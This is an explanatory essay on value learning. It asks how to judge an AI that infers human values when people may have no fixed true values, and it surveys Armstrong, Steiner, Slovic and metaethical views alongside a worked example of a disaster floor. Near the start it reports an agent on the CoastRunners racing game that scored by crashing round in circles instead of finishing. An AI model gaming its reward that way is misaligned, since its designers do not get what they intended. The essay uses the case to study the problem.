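# How to Judge a Value Learner When There Are No True Human Values to Match

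## Value learning and why there may be nothing to match

A value learner is an AI system that works out what people value from evidence such as what they do, say or rate highly, and chooses its actions accordingly. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act reliably in line with people's values, and it exists because writing those values down by hand goes wrong even in toy settings. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train software to act, a programmer supplies a reward function that gives a number to each action in each situation, and the software searches for behaviour that earns a high total. One agent trained this way on the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course because it found a bug that let it score by crashing round in circles.

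A value learner is meant to arrive at a good reward function by studying people. Most discussions of whether it has succeeded assume that people have a complete set of true values before anyone asks about them, and that success means matching that set. Such a set may not exist, because people's values may be partly constructed as someone interprets, reconciles and extends them. If so, "the AI got our values wrong" has to mean something other than a mismatch. Researchers have proposed several other standards for success: that the result be good enough and never disastrous, that it hold up under different reasonable readings of the same person, that it come from a sound process, or that it do at least as well as human decision-makers facing the same choices.

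### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual training procedure by looking for a reward function that would explain someone's observed actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace the method to papers from 2000 and 2004 that searched for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work instead assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value of the option), so better options are likelier but mistakes still happen. Inferring a reward is harder than copying the behaviour, but it is useful when the system has to do better than the person it observed or act in situations that person never encountered.

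Chatbot developers use a similar method. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model writes two answers to one prompt and a rater marks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these marks and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. A common fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the score. This is noisy rationality applied to two options, and it treats each choice as a slightly noisy measurement of a score that already existed.

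In the usual picture, the person has a true function V, the system learns a function U, and the whole problem of value learning is the distance between them. The technical literature measures the damage as regret, which is the best available result minus the result the system achieved, both scored by V.

Goodhart's law also applies here. It describes the tendency of a stand-in measure to stop tracking the goal once it is strongly optimised. A hundred-question test may show fairly well how much a school's pupils know, until the school reorganises itself around those questions. Some of the options that score best on a stand-in do so by luck, and some are extreme in other ways, far from the ordinary cases where the measure tracked the goal. Others raise the measure without doing anything for the goal. If U takes the place of the test and V the place of education, the law becomes a warning about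 value learners, which researchers have since developed into formal results. Like regret, though, the warning applies only if there is a V.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including every bias, such as forgetfulness or short-sightedness. Given R, p outputs a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows π and the environment perfectly, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing from further observation.

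Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The learner also cannot estimate how strongly the behaviour supports a given R without a prior over planners, which the behaviour does not supply. They compare this with Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever the learner does, its regret under some candidate reward function will be at least half the worst possible.

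None of that is surprising for a learner with no assumptions about planners, as they admit, and the usual fix is to prefer simple explanations. Their main result is that this fix fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. Any compatible pair yields π with one short instruction (apply p to R), so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. But one can easily build silly pairs from π that are barely more complex. One has a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 otherwise, and a planner that maximises reward. Another negates that reward and uses a planner that minimises it, which produces the same behaviour. A third has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs π regardless.

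The flip also works on a sensible explanation. If we reverse the wants in the best available account of someone's wants and weaknesses, and reverse the planner to match, the new account predicts the same actions and is about as short.

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, lists the same kinds of pair in general terms, and all of them fit the behavior of a woman who eats cake every night.

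| Reading | What she wants | How wants become actions | What a system acting on this reading would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | She takes what she wants most | Keep the fridge stocked |
| Weak-willed dieter | To lose weight | The next ten minutes count for too much | Keep cake out of the house |
| Anti-rational agent | Anything but cake | She reliably takes what she wants least | Remove the cake, and everything else she habitually chooses |
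| Indifferent agent | Nothing in particular | She eats cake whatever she wants | Anything at all |

More evidence about her behavior helps only an observer who already believes something about how people fail to act on their wishes. Suppose she also throws out the leftovers every Sunday and buys a new cake on Monday. Most people would conclude that she is a dieter, but a cake-lover who prefers fresh cake might do the same. On the anti-rational reading, throwing out the leftovers is one more thing she did against her wishes.

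The sign flip is the firmest part of this result, since it needs only a programming language in which negation takes little code. The claim about silly pairs also depends on the language, and someone could contrive one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but concede that what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. They conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than the silly ones, and defend this with examples. A description of anchoring (the pull of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay) would have to specify how strong it is, for which goods and in whom. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people within a culture, and in one person depending on the order of the questions, so whoever writes the explanation adds some of their own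 judgement to it. I find the examples persuasive but not conclusive. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign flip would still leave a learner that prefers simple explanations unable to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

People can infer each other's wishes, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, which cannot be learned from observation alone. They hope that building a small set of these assumptions into the learner would let it work out from data what people want.

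### The choices inside any inference

The woman could still have true values that her behaviour doesn't reveal. Charlie Steiner, who has written at length on Goodhart's law and value learning, denies that people contain any such V. He describes a human being as a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent under a narrow range of conditions. Somebody has to make a series of choices to get values out of a human, and Steiner lists them.

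Anyone measuring the woman's values must first choose the state of the environment in which to measure them. They must also decide which physical system the values belong to, whether her brain alone or also the gut hormones that make her hungry and the calorie app that sends her reminders. They must choose whether to infer the values from her actions, her words or what goes on in her head. They must resolve conflicts between measurements, because at breakfast she regrets what she looked forward to at nine the night before. Finally, they must extend the result to situations she has never met, such as having a pill that removes the craving altogether. Steiner claims that no single way of making these choices is privileged and that different ways can lead to very different values.

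Extension to new cases is probably the least familiar item. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts a goal depends on break down. His example is physics abandoning the ether. Ordinary values can splinter too. He has pointed out elsewhere that a liking for "natural" products makes little sense in a sufficiently altered world, though its associations with health, tradition, and clean air and water might carry over, and someone would have to decide which of them to keep.

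Armstrong's own research programme tries to make all these choices openly. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons in someone's mental model between situations along one dimension, other things equal, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor" or "I'd rather not go down that alley and get mugged." Starting from these comparisons rather than from behaviour avoids the theorem about behaviour, but Armstrong acknowledges that this is a normative assumption, which the facts don't force on anyone. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences or about how to interpret and combine them, such as wanting to be more generous or to have fewer biases. A synthesis is a procedure that combines all these partial and conflicting preferences into something that can guide action, or the result of that procedure. Roughly, Armstrong's version gives each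 partial preference a weight, extends it to new situations and adds up the results, with meta-preferences raising or lowering the weights. He asks that the outcome be adequate, which is a weaker demand than correctness.

He collects the partial preferences by asking hypothetical questions, which he keeps short because a question can create the preference it asks about.

### Preferences that change with the question

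Psychologists have known this since at least 1971, when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people about the same gambles in two ways (*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*). In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to each if they owned one.

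If students' choices and prices both came from one underlying value, students would put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) later put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it. Students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strong as those who did not, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

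Carelessness could in principle produce such a pattern. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each student truly prefers the safe bet with some probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Under this model, the answers in their three experiments imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability p. The model still did not fit when they set p to one half, which gives that maximum.

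The third experiment had only 14 participants, but they played for real money after long individual instruction. Six of them always reversed in the predicted direction and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, yet had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and tried to talk them out of the inconsistency. Six gave way quickly. Three held out until the experimenter explained how someone could repeatedly take points from them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they liked better, and buying that back at their own low price. Two refused to change their answers and insisted that both sets were how they felt.

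The proposed explanation is that the two questions trigger different mental procedures. When people name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually too little. When they choose, they have no such starting point and focus more on the odds.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews what followed. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, listed 13 possible objections and designed experiments to make the effect go away, but it persisted. Similar effects appear outside gambling. When offered two road-safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences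 during elicitation. He quotes with approval the suggestion that designers of environmental surveys should see themselves as architects who help build values rather than archaeologists who uncover them.

The same review reports, as counter-evidence, that two later teams did eliminate reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have revealed a true preference that people already had, but it is equally possible that the market trained a consistent preference into people who had lacked one, and the data cannot distinguish the two. Slovic applies the claim only to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgery or the value of a wetland. Nothing in these experiments suggests that basic preferences, such as not wanting to be burned, form only when someone asks about them. This limit does little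 to help value learners, because they would have to extrapolate most in unfamiliar choices. A reward model also learns from choices between pairs of answers, and Slovic's evidence gives reason to expect that the same people would rank the same answers differently if they put a price on each one instead.

### Whether hard inference means no answer

One reader of Steiner's argument objected that it proves less than it claims. Suppose we model a person as an agent with beliefs and goals and look for the settings that fit best. It is trivially true that no settings will fit perfectly. The interesting claim would be that no settings come close to predicting the person, and Steiner's list of choices does not establish that. The list shows that good settings would be hard to find or define, but they could still exist. The same reader thought Goodhart's law still applies if there are no true values.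 The law shows that proxies are dangerous even in the best case, where a true V exists, so without one the problem gets worse, or at least changes.

Steiner replied that he was mainly criticizing a naive way of judging, which assumes that humans have a utility function and grades the AI by comparing its results with that function. He wanted to know how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard of that kind. The reader answered that this still conflated two complaints, that the framing is wrong and that it is too difficult to use. Steiner took the point as a request to be clearer.

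The objection seems right that a list of difficulties cannot show that a person has no true values. But its proposed test, whether some settings predict the person well, cannot identify the single V that the usual picture needs. The rational and anti-rational readings of the cake-eater both predict her perfectly, yet they imply different things about what to do for her. Neither predictive accuracy nor brevity singles one out as V. If normative assumptions do, then V depends partly on which assumptions someone adopted, which is most of what Steiner was claiming.

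### What the field measures instead

Little of this has reached everyday practice. In August 2026 Smart and colleagues reported on 94 papers about value alignment, which they had scored against a list of questions. To choose them, they gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential papers on training models from human feedback, ranked these by citations and kept the ones that treat values as a central concern. Of the 94, 79% neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them and 87% rely on some form of utility maximisation. About 91% do not specify which group's values they address.

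The sample favours these findings, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback will mostly use human feedback, which has preferences and maximisation built in. Smart and colleagues themselves call the 87% unsurprising. The headline figure of 79% also depends on a difficult judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a paper defines value only 75% of the time, and the kappa statistic, which discounts agreement by chance, was a low 0.22. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, with a kappa of 0.47, so that finding is more reliable. It also fits the claim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the preference-based approach dominates both theory and practice, often under the names "reward" and "utility".

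In most of this work, ratings take the place of V. A system does well if raters prefer its answers, and the raters are increasingly language models themselves. A few researchers have acknowledged whose preferences such a score represents. In a 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which Smart and colleagues quote, Long Ouyang and others at OpenAI wrote that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to any broader notion of human values.

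## What counts as an error when there is no true answer

Armstrong wants his synthesis of a person's preferences to avoid disasters, though he points out that this sounds confused. He defines the synthesis as what the person prefers, all things considered. A critic would need criteria to call it a disaster, and the only criteria Armstrong recognises are human preferences, which the synthesis should already include.

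Part of his answer is that they do go in. If a procedure badly extended someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth, those preferences might add up to a case for killing everyone. But the same person has a strong and very general preference against killing everyone, which should outweigh that case. This works as long as the procedure has recorded that preference and given it roughly the weight it has for the person.

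Armstrong also answers that some things people care about do not fit the format of partial preferences, which are narrow comparisons, because they concern the whole finished product. One example is the fear of a siren world, a future that looks attractive to anyone who inspects it but is terrible in ways the inspection misses. Armstrong thinks that turning this fear into an ordinary meta-preference, perhaps about what an AI playing devil's advocate could tell us, would lose the point, especially because people only partly understand the fear. He would keep a few such considerations outside the synthesis and have people, or an AI, check the result against them. One form of this check is a "Last Judge", a final reviewer, which he thinks is sensible where a mistake would do more harm than perfection would do good.

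These checks are not part of the synthesis, but they do not reintroduce true values, because they are still things that people want. If researchers learned to state the fear of siren worlds exactly, they could add it to the inputs, and someone could then ask how the enlarged synthesis could be a disaster. Armstrong's answer therefore works only while some worries have not been added to the inputs. Some worries will probably always be left out, but the final check then depends on the ones people understand least.

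The other problem is that the worries may be the designers' rather than the person's. Armstrong separates the designers' preferences about the synthesis from those of the person it describes. He accepts that designers may have to override the person, since most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences, and asks only that designers know when they are doing it. For that person, the Last Judge is an outside standard after all, set by the designers.

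### The case that only factual mistakes count

A sceptic would say that Armstrong has no grounds for talking about failure here, because a mistake is a mismatch between a representation and the thing it represents. A map can be mistaken because there is a real coastline for it to match. If nobody has true values, a synthesis represents nothing, and two different syntheses of one person's values are like two designs for the same garden. Either may rest on a factual mistake, such as one about what a medicine does, but otherwise calling one of them wrong only expresses a preference for the other.

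The sceptic has a reply to each attempt to add another kind of error. If we propose inconsistency, the sceptic replies that inconsistent wishes are merely hard to satisfy together, whereas inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. If the person objects to the system's interpretation of them, the objection is one more preference, which the procedure either counted or missed. The sceptic also rejects the complaint that a synthesis is absurdly complicated, like a curve that wiggles through every data point. Statisticians distrust such curves because simpler ones are usually a better guide to the truth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same worry about ethical views and asks, "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?"

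The sceptic seems right about simplicity. Armstrong does not want elegance for its own sake either, and he fears that searching for an elegant synthesis might sacrifice preferences people really have. But the sceptic's overall position is hard to hold, because facts alone are not enough to correct a factual mistake.

Armstrong's *Being wrong in ethics* describes a believer who longs to sing God's praise in heaven. Armstrong is an atheist and assumes for the example that there is no God (he suggests that religious readers imagine a god they do not believe in). The sceptic will agree that her preference rests on a factual mistake, but that doesn't settle what she would want without the mistake. Armstrong splits her wish into simpler preferences: she values humility, enjoys the ecstasy of worship, thinks holiness matters and feels that she owes thanks. The preferences for humility and ecstasy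 survive unchanged. The gratitude disappears if she feels it only towards God, but if she also feels it towards her parents and teachers, then thanking God was one instance of a preference that survives. Holiness needs splitting again, perhaps into ritual and feelings of transcendence. She has also overlooked that nobody alive could enjoy singing hymns for ever, so she would have to become a very different person, with most of her tastes and her sense of humour irrelevant.

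A system that read all this as a love of choral music would have misread her, even though it made no mistake about God. The sceptic can answer that her gratitude to her parents is a fact about her, and that the system got such facts wrong. But that answer doesn't cover the decision to split the wish up at all. Armstrong favours splitting it because he suspects that a word like "holiness" has more warm associations than its parts do. She might say that she wanted God and that the parts are no consolation. So a sceptic who admits factual mistakes also has to admit that some repairs are better than others, even though the facts aren't enough to rank them all.

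Crispin Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, challenges John Mackie's view that moral statements are meant to be true but never are, because the world contains no moral properties. Defenders of that view usually add that some moral claims are still acceptable by a standard other than truth. If ordinary moral discussion uses such a standard, Wright asks, why not explain moral truth in terms of it and drop the charge of universal error? He allows that belief in moral properties might be too deeply built into moral discussion for this to work, but he knows of no promising argument that it is.

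The same question applies to value learners. People already distinguish good and bad accounts of what a friend wants, and they give reasons when they disagree. The sceptic would have to show that this whole practice is confused. Carlsmith does not claim this, since he allows that people can presumably make predictable ethical errors.

Wright also gives an example of an error that is neither factual nor a matter of taste. Someone accepts that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then helping a thief is wrong, but does not accept that helping a thief is wrong. On one account of moral language, this person has merely failed to develop an attitude that they would approve of having. Wright thinks this description is far too mild, because the person has failed to reason. A value learner that accepted the first two judgements but planned as if the third were false would make the same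 error.

### Errors that survive

False beliefs are the easiest errors to recognise. In one of Armstrong's examples, a man wants to date a particular woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. If he is wrong about that, Armstrong's synthesis keeps his wishes for happiness and respect and steers him away from her. A wish that depends on the belief that trees can think becomes only a preference about what to do if they could. The learner can have false beliefs too, for example if it mistakes a guest's politeness for enjoyment.

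A learner can also err by leaving out preferences. Suppose it plans an old man's week from his purchases and his calendar. It gives him the quiet he likes but never arranges a visit from his brother, because he has never paid for one or written one down. He would recognise the missing wish as soon as someone mentioned it. The recognition has to be quick to count as evidence of an omission, since a long conversation might create the wish.

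Sometimes a learner has all the evidence but interprets it in a way that the person rejects. Steiner describes a system that learns from human ratings and ends up treating whatever makes people press the "like" button as good. This rule may predict button presses at least as well as any other. But people want to be interpreted as fallible agents with beliefs and desires, who may press the button because someone has put a pleasant picture in front of the camera. Steiner concludes that we distrust such a learner because it ignores our meta-preferences, meaning our preferences about how we are interpreted.

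Not every objection to a value learner's result should count as an error. Almost everyone objects when a machine tells them what they really want, and Armstrong notes that this reaction resembles a preference for rejecting any synthesis of their values. If every such objection counted as an error, no value learner could succeed. Armstrong thinks people are objecting to how the result was reached, not to its content, and he suggests letting them help construct it. A more specific complaint, such as "don't go by what I say when I'm drunk", does identify an error, because the designers could have used a different rule.

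Arbitrary choices can cause errors even when nobody objects to them. Armstrong's procedure leaves many choices open, including how to put preferences of different kinds on a common scale, and he hopes they will not matter much. But suppose that on one scale the old man's wish for independence outweighs his fear of falling, so he stays in his house. On another, equally defensible scale, he moves to a care home. A learner that reports either answer as what he wants is mistaken, because the programmer's choice of scale decided the answer. Similarly, a learner that watched Lichtenstein and Slovic's students choose between bets would often have given them a different bet than a learner that asked them for prices.

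Finally, a learner can extend preferences to cases where it no longer makes sense to say the person has any. One commenter on Armstrong's plan valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but did not know how to apply this to an arbitrary physical system, because there was no way to tell whether the system contained a mind having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. Software that fits a curve to someone's answers will still give a score to every possible arrangement of matter. Far enough from ordinary life, the scores reflect the fitting method much more than the person, and a learner errs if it acts on them as preferences. As a precaution, Armstrong proposes giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations and counting ambiguity in such situations as a slight drawback.

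### Wrong people and evil people

Armstrong limits how much a synthesis of people's values should correct. The synthesis will leave out their mistakes but keep their evil values, such as bigotry.

The two differ in whether the person keeps the preference after discovering its flaw. *Being wrong in ethics* uses the example of Armstrong's own preference for a world in which people spontaneously help each other. He realised that he had been assuming spontaneous help would be as efficient as markets. His preference was wrong as long as he overlooked this problem. He now sees it and still mildly wants such a world, even if it is somewhat less efficient, so his preference is no longer wrong. Nobody else has to share it.

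A landlord might turn away foreign tenants because he believes they don't pay. If the payment records would change his mind, he is wrong, and the synthesis drops the preference. If he reads the records and still refuses, the synthesis keeps it. Most real prejudice probably mixes the two, and a learner would have to estimate what a person would want if better informed, which may depend on who informs them and how.

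In Armstrong's view, a learner that serves the second landlord has done its job, though many people would say it has failed. Any remedy belongs to a separate step, in which someone combines the preferences of different people. He has suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences then, for what he thinks are strong game-theoretic reasons. So "the AI got our values wrong" can mean that it misread a person, or that it read the person correctly but should not have obeyed. Only the first is an error in the synthesis.

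The philosopher Sharon Street takes a similar view of reasons for action in general. By her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. People can be badly wrong by this test. A woman who thinks she has reason to work every weekend may find that this judgement doesn't hold up against what she thinks about her children and her health.

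The test can use only the person's own judgements. Street denies that reasoning alone commits anyone to particular moral conclusions. Philosophers challenge this view with the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose other judgements are all consistent with that aim. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to make others suffer, though everyone else has good reason to stop him.

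On Street's view, a value learner fails when it acts on a judgement that the person's other judgements would overturn. A learner that serves Caligula well does not fail on this view. By her test, a learner can be wrong without any standard outside the person, which the sceptic did not allow. But the test doesn't always give one answer. When two of the woman's judgements conflict, scrutiny may permit her to give up either, and a learner that decides for her is again choosing arbitrarily.

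### Whether the deepest values can be mistaken

Street's Caligula cannot be wrong about what he values most. Simon Blackburn has tried to avoid saying this about anyone. He is an expressivist, which means he thinks moral statements express attitudes rather than describe moral facts. His programme, quasi-realism, aims to show that expressivists can still talk about moral truth and error. Suppose Anna worries that she may be wrong about eating meat. On Blackburn's account, she is worrying that she would change her mind after some improvement, such as learning more or becoming more sympathetic.

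Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that Blackburn's account covers many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it fails for fundamental error, meaning a mistaken view that would survive every change its holder would count as an improvement. Anna can think that Ben has made a fundamental error, because she can disapprove of his view while believing that no such change would alter it. She cannot think this of herself, because on Blackburn's account she has nothing to worry about if no improvement would change her view. Quasi-realism therefore commits each person to thinking that others can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that they themselves cannot.

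Blackburn replied in 2009 that quasi-realism does not commit Anna to saying that a view of hers must be right if it would survive every improvement. Saying so would express a smug moral attitude, which she is free to reject. Sebastian Köhler answered that Egan's challenge can be restated as a demand that Blackburn explain what state of mind Anna is in when she thinks "I would never give this up, and it may be wrong". Michael Ridge has since tried to explain this, and argues that Egan switches at a key point between what an improvement *would* do to a view and what it *could* do.

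If designers applied Blackburn's test of improvement to a value learner, the learner would fail by acting on a value that the person would have given up after learning more or thinking harder. The test would need a rule about who brings about changes in the person's values, because a learner free to choose the changes could talk people into endorsing whatever it did.

Egan's asymmetry would matter most to the designers. A team that acts as Last Judge can conclude that a user's deepest values are mistaken, but it could never use the same test to detect a fundamental mistake in its own values, because it judges by them. Blackburn's reply lets the team admit that such a mistake is possible, but doesn't give it a way to find one.

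### Whether judgement finds values or settles them

Wright has a more general way of asking what could make a careful judgement wrong. He takes it from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the pious acts. Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, and Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them. Wherever good judgement and the facts agree, Wright asks whether the judgement tracks a fact that was there anyway or settles what the fact is.

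The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out the test Wright proposes. Start with a claim of the following form: in good conditions, a thing has some quality if and only if a suitable judge thinks it does. Wright holds that judgement settles the matter only if

1. anyone who has the concept can know the claim by reflection, without evidence;
2. the good conditions amount to more than "whatever it takes to judge correctly";
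3. the good conditions presuppose no facts about which things have the quality;
4. nothing else explains better why the other conditions hold.

Colour passes the test, because the judgement of someone with normal sight who looks attentively at a surface in daylight settles whether it is red. Shape fails, because measurement with a ruler overrides how a shape looks, and we know only from experience that careful looking agrees with rulers. A person's intentions pass with a qualification. What she sincerely says she intends stands unless her conduct shows that she is deceiving herself.

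Moral judgement fails the test. Wright's example is the judgement that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge would need to examine Jones's motives and what he could foresee, pay full attention and make no mistake of fact or logic. The judge would also need sound moral principles or sensibilities, and nobody can say who has those without relying on the kind of moral facts the judge was supposed to settle.

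What counts as a value learner's error depends largely on which of these cases preferences resemble. If they are like shapes, every sincere and well-informed judgement about what a person wants could be wrong, and we again have a hidden V. If they are like intentions, a learner fails when it overrides what a person says she wants without evidence from her conduct that she is mistaken. This standard would suit wishes about dinner, and it gives self-reports more weight than a learner that looks for the best-fitting explanation of behaviour would.

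Many decisions in a synthesis look more like Jones's remark. Designers who ask for a reasonable interpretation, or for raters with good judgement, have to say what counts as reasonable or good, and will use some of their own values to do so.

Wright does not conclude from this that moral truth might lie beyond human reach. He compares morality with comedy, where it makes no sense to suppose that a situation is funny even though no human could ever recognise that it is. He thinks many people would feel much the same about a moral quality that an ordinarily receptive and careful thinker could never detect. In such areas, he proposes, truth can consist in what he calls superassertibility. Roughly, a claim is superassertible if some justification for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information.

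A learner's account of someone's values would then be wrong if careful inquiry would eventually undermine every justification for it. Under this standard, the account must do more than fit the person's other judgements, because other people can also inquire into it. The standard doesn't depend on any fact that all inquiry would miss. It shares the difficulty with Jones's judge, because deciding who counts as a careful inquirer is partly a moral question.

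### Steiner's question

Steiner wanted to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard, and has little difficulty doing so for blatant failures. The programmers of the boat that circled and crashed wanted it to win the race, and anyone watching can say that they did not get what they wanted. This judgment requires only our everyday habit of treating people as agents who want things and sometimes make mistakes. Steiner cautions that the explanation is finely tuned to fit common sense in the boat race, and would stop fitting if we required the programmers' preferences to hold in every context.

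Steiner tried to redescribe well-known failures without mentioning true values, and found that in many of them people were straightforwardly wrong about what their system would do. He had less to say about cases that are not obvious. Suppose a learner proposes an unfamiliar way of organising a town. Its residents disagree about the plan and change their answers when someone rewords the question, and nothing they want clearly rules it out. A formal account of misalignment has to specify what to compare this plan with, and each of the standards proposed in place of correctness would compare it with something different.

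## The view that a value learner should be adequate and avoid disaster

Armstrong would judge the plan for the town by whether it is good enough for its residents and whether it risks anything terrible. This is an adequacy standard, which requires a synthesis to be good enough for its use rather than correct. He proposed it in a 2019 research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a goal that an AI system could safely pursue. He gave this approach a 10% chance, or a little more, of leading to a safe AI, and thought it 95% likely that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

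Armstrong settles for adequacy partly because he distrusts the search for an ideal. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved version wants the same. After some steps he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he removes the humans because they damage mountains. Every version approves of the next, and the last may be perfectly consistent. Armstrong wants a synthesis that stays close to the original person, even if it is messier. He doesn't give that person a veto, though, because some of their preferences rest on false beliefs.

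### Where "good enough" enters

Armstrong's procedure has to reach an answer for anyone, including people who have never thought about how to combine their preferences. He therefore gives each step a default, which the person's own meta-preferences can override. He claims only that these defaults are acceptable. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a sympathetic reply, describes first sorting the preferences by level, then combining them from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level.

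Suppose someone would rather see tonight's film with a friend than alone. This preference is very narrow, so the system has to group it with others about films and friends and fit a general rule to the group. A rule that fits every recorded preference exactly may be useless for new cases, while a very simple rule may erase something the person cares about. Armstrong worries more about the second mistake, so he simplifies only slightly. The rule also has to cover odd cases, such as whether a friend in convincing virtual reality counts as company.

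The system then weights the general preferences by how strongly the person feels about them and adds them up. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. Preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only the truth, seem more fragile to him. By default, he combines these in a way that is closer to taking the lowest score than to adding, so that the person does not lose too much on any of them.

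The system must put the preferences on a common scale before adding them. As of 2019, Armstrong's choice was to give the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. He had looked for an intrinsically good method with all the formal properties he wanted and found none, though several methods seemed acceptable to him.

Armstrong is not worried that small changes in the synthesis could alter the outcome a great deal, because he expects them to change its quality very little, as judged informally by people's present preferences. His example uses two views about future populations. Under total utilitarianism, the goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and under average utilitarianism, it is to maximise welfare per person. A powerful AI that mixed them 45 to 55 would build a very different future from one that mixed them 50 to 50, and each future would be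 very bad by the standard of the other mixture. But someone who gives the two views about equal weight does not weight them at exactly 50% each. Armstrong argues that if 50/50 is no disaster for that person, 45/55 shouldn't be one either. He adds that neither future would be acceptable in practice, since both views leave out most of what people care about.

### How a poor approximation can choose a good world

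Nobody could compute the whole synthesis, because it depends on millions of answers to questions that nobody has asked. Armstrong expects the ideal synthesis, U, to differ greatly by most formal measures from V, the version that a real system could compute. Yet he argues that a world chosen by maximising V would still rank highly according to U.

Five possible worlds are enough to show how this could happen. W is a rival approximation, which equals U except in the last row.

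| World | Ideal synthesis U | Approximation V | Rival W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 101 |

A system that maximises V chooses B, which is worth 90 under U. A system that maximises W chooses E, the worst world available. Yet W has the smaller average error. Its errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 101, for a mean of 20.2, while V's are 60, 5, 30, 15 and 0, for a mean of 22. A designer who picked the approximation with the smaller average error would therefore pick W, and the system would choose the disastrous world.

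Average distance is the wrong measure because a maximiser's choice depends only on which world scores highest. V's largest error was to underrate A by 60 points, but this lost only 10 points because B was nearly as good. W's only error was to overrate a terrible world, and this lost 100. If B became impossible, V would choose C, which U scores at 60. Whether 60 is good enough depends on the disaster floor, the level that outcomes must not fall below, whatever else the value learner gets right. V passes a floor of 50 with or without B, but passes a floor of 70 only while B is possible. In general, an approximation is safe on a given set of worlds if it scores some world above the floor higher than every world below it, even if its other scores are wrong.

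The numbers show that a bad copy can be safe, but not that real approximations will have errors like V's rather than W's. With five worlds, W's failure required one large error in one particular place. Such an error has many more chances to matter when a system searches billions of worlds.

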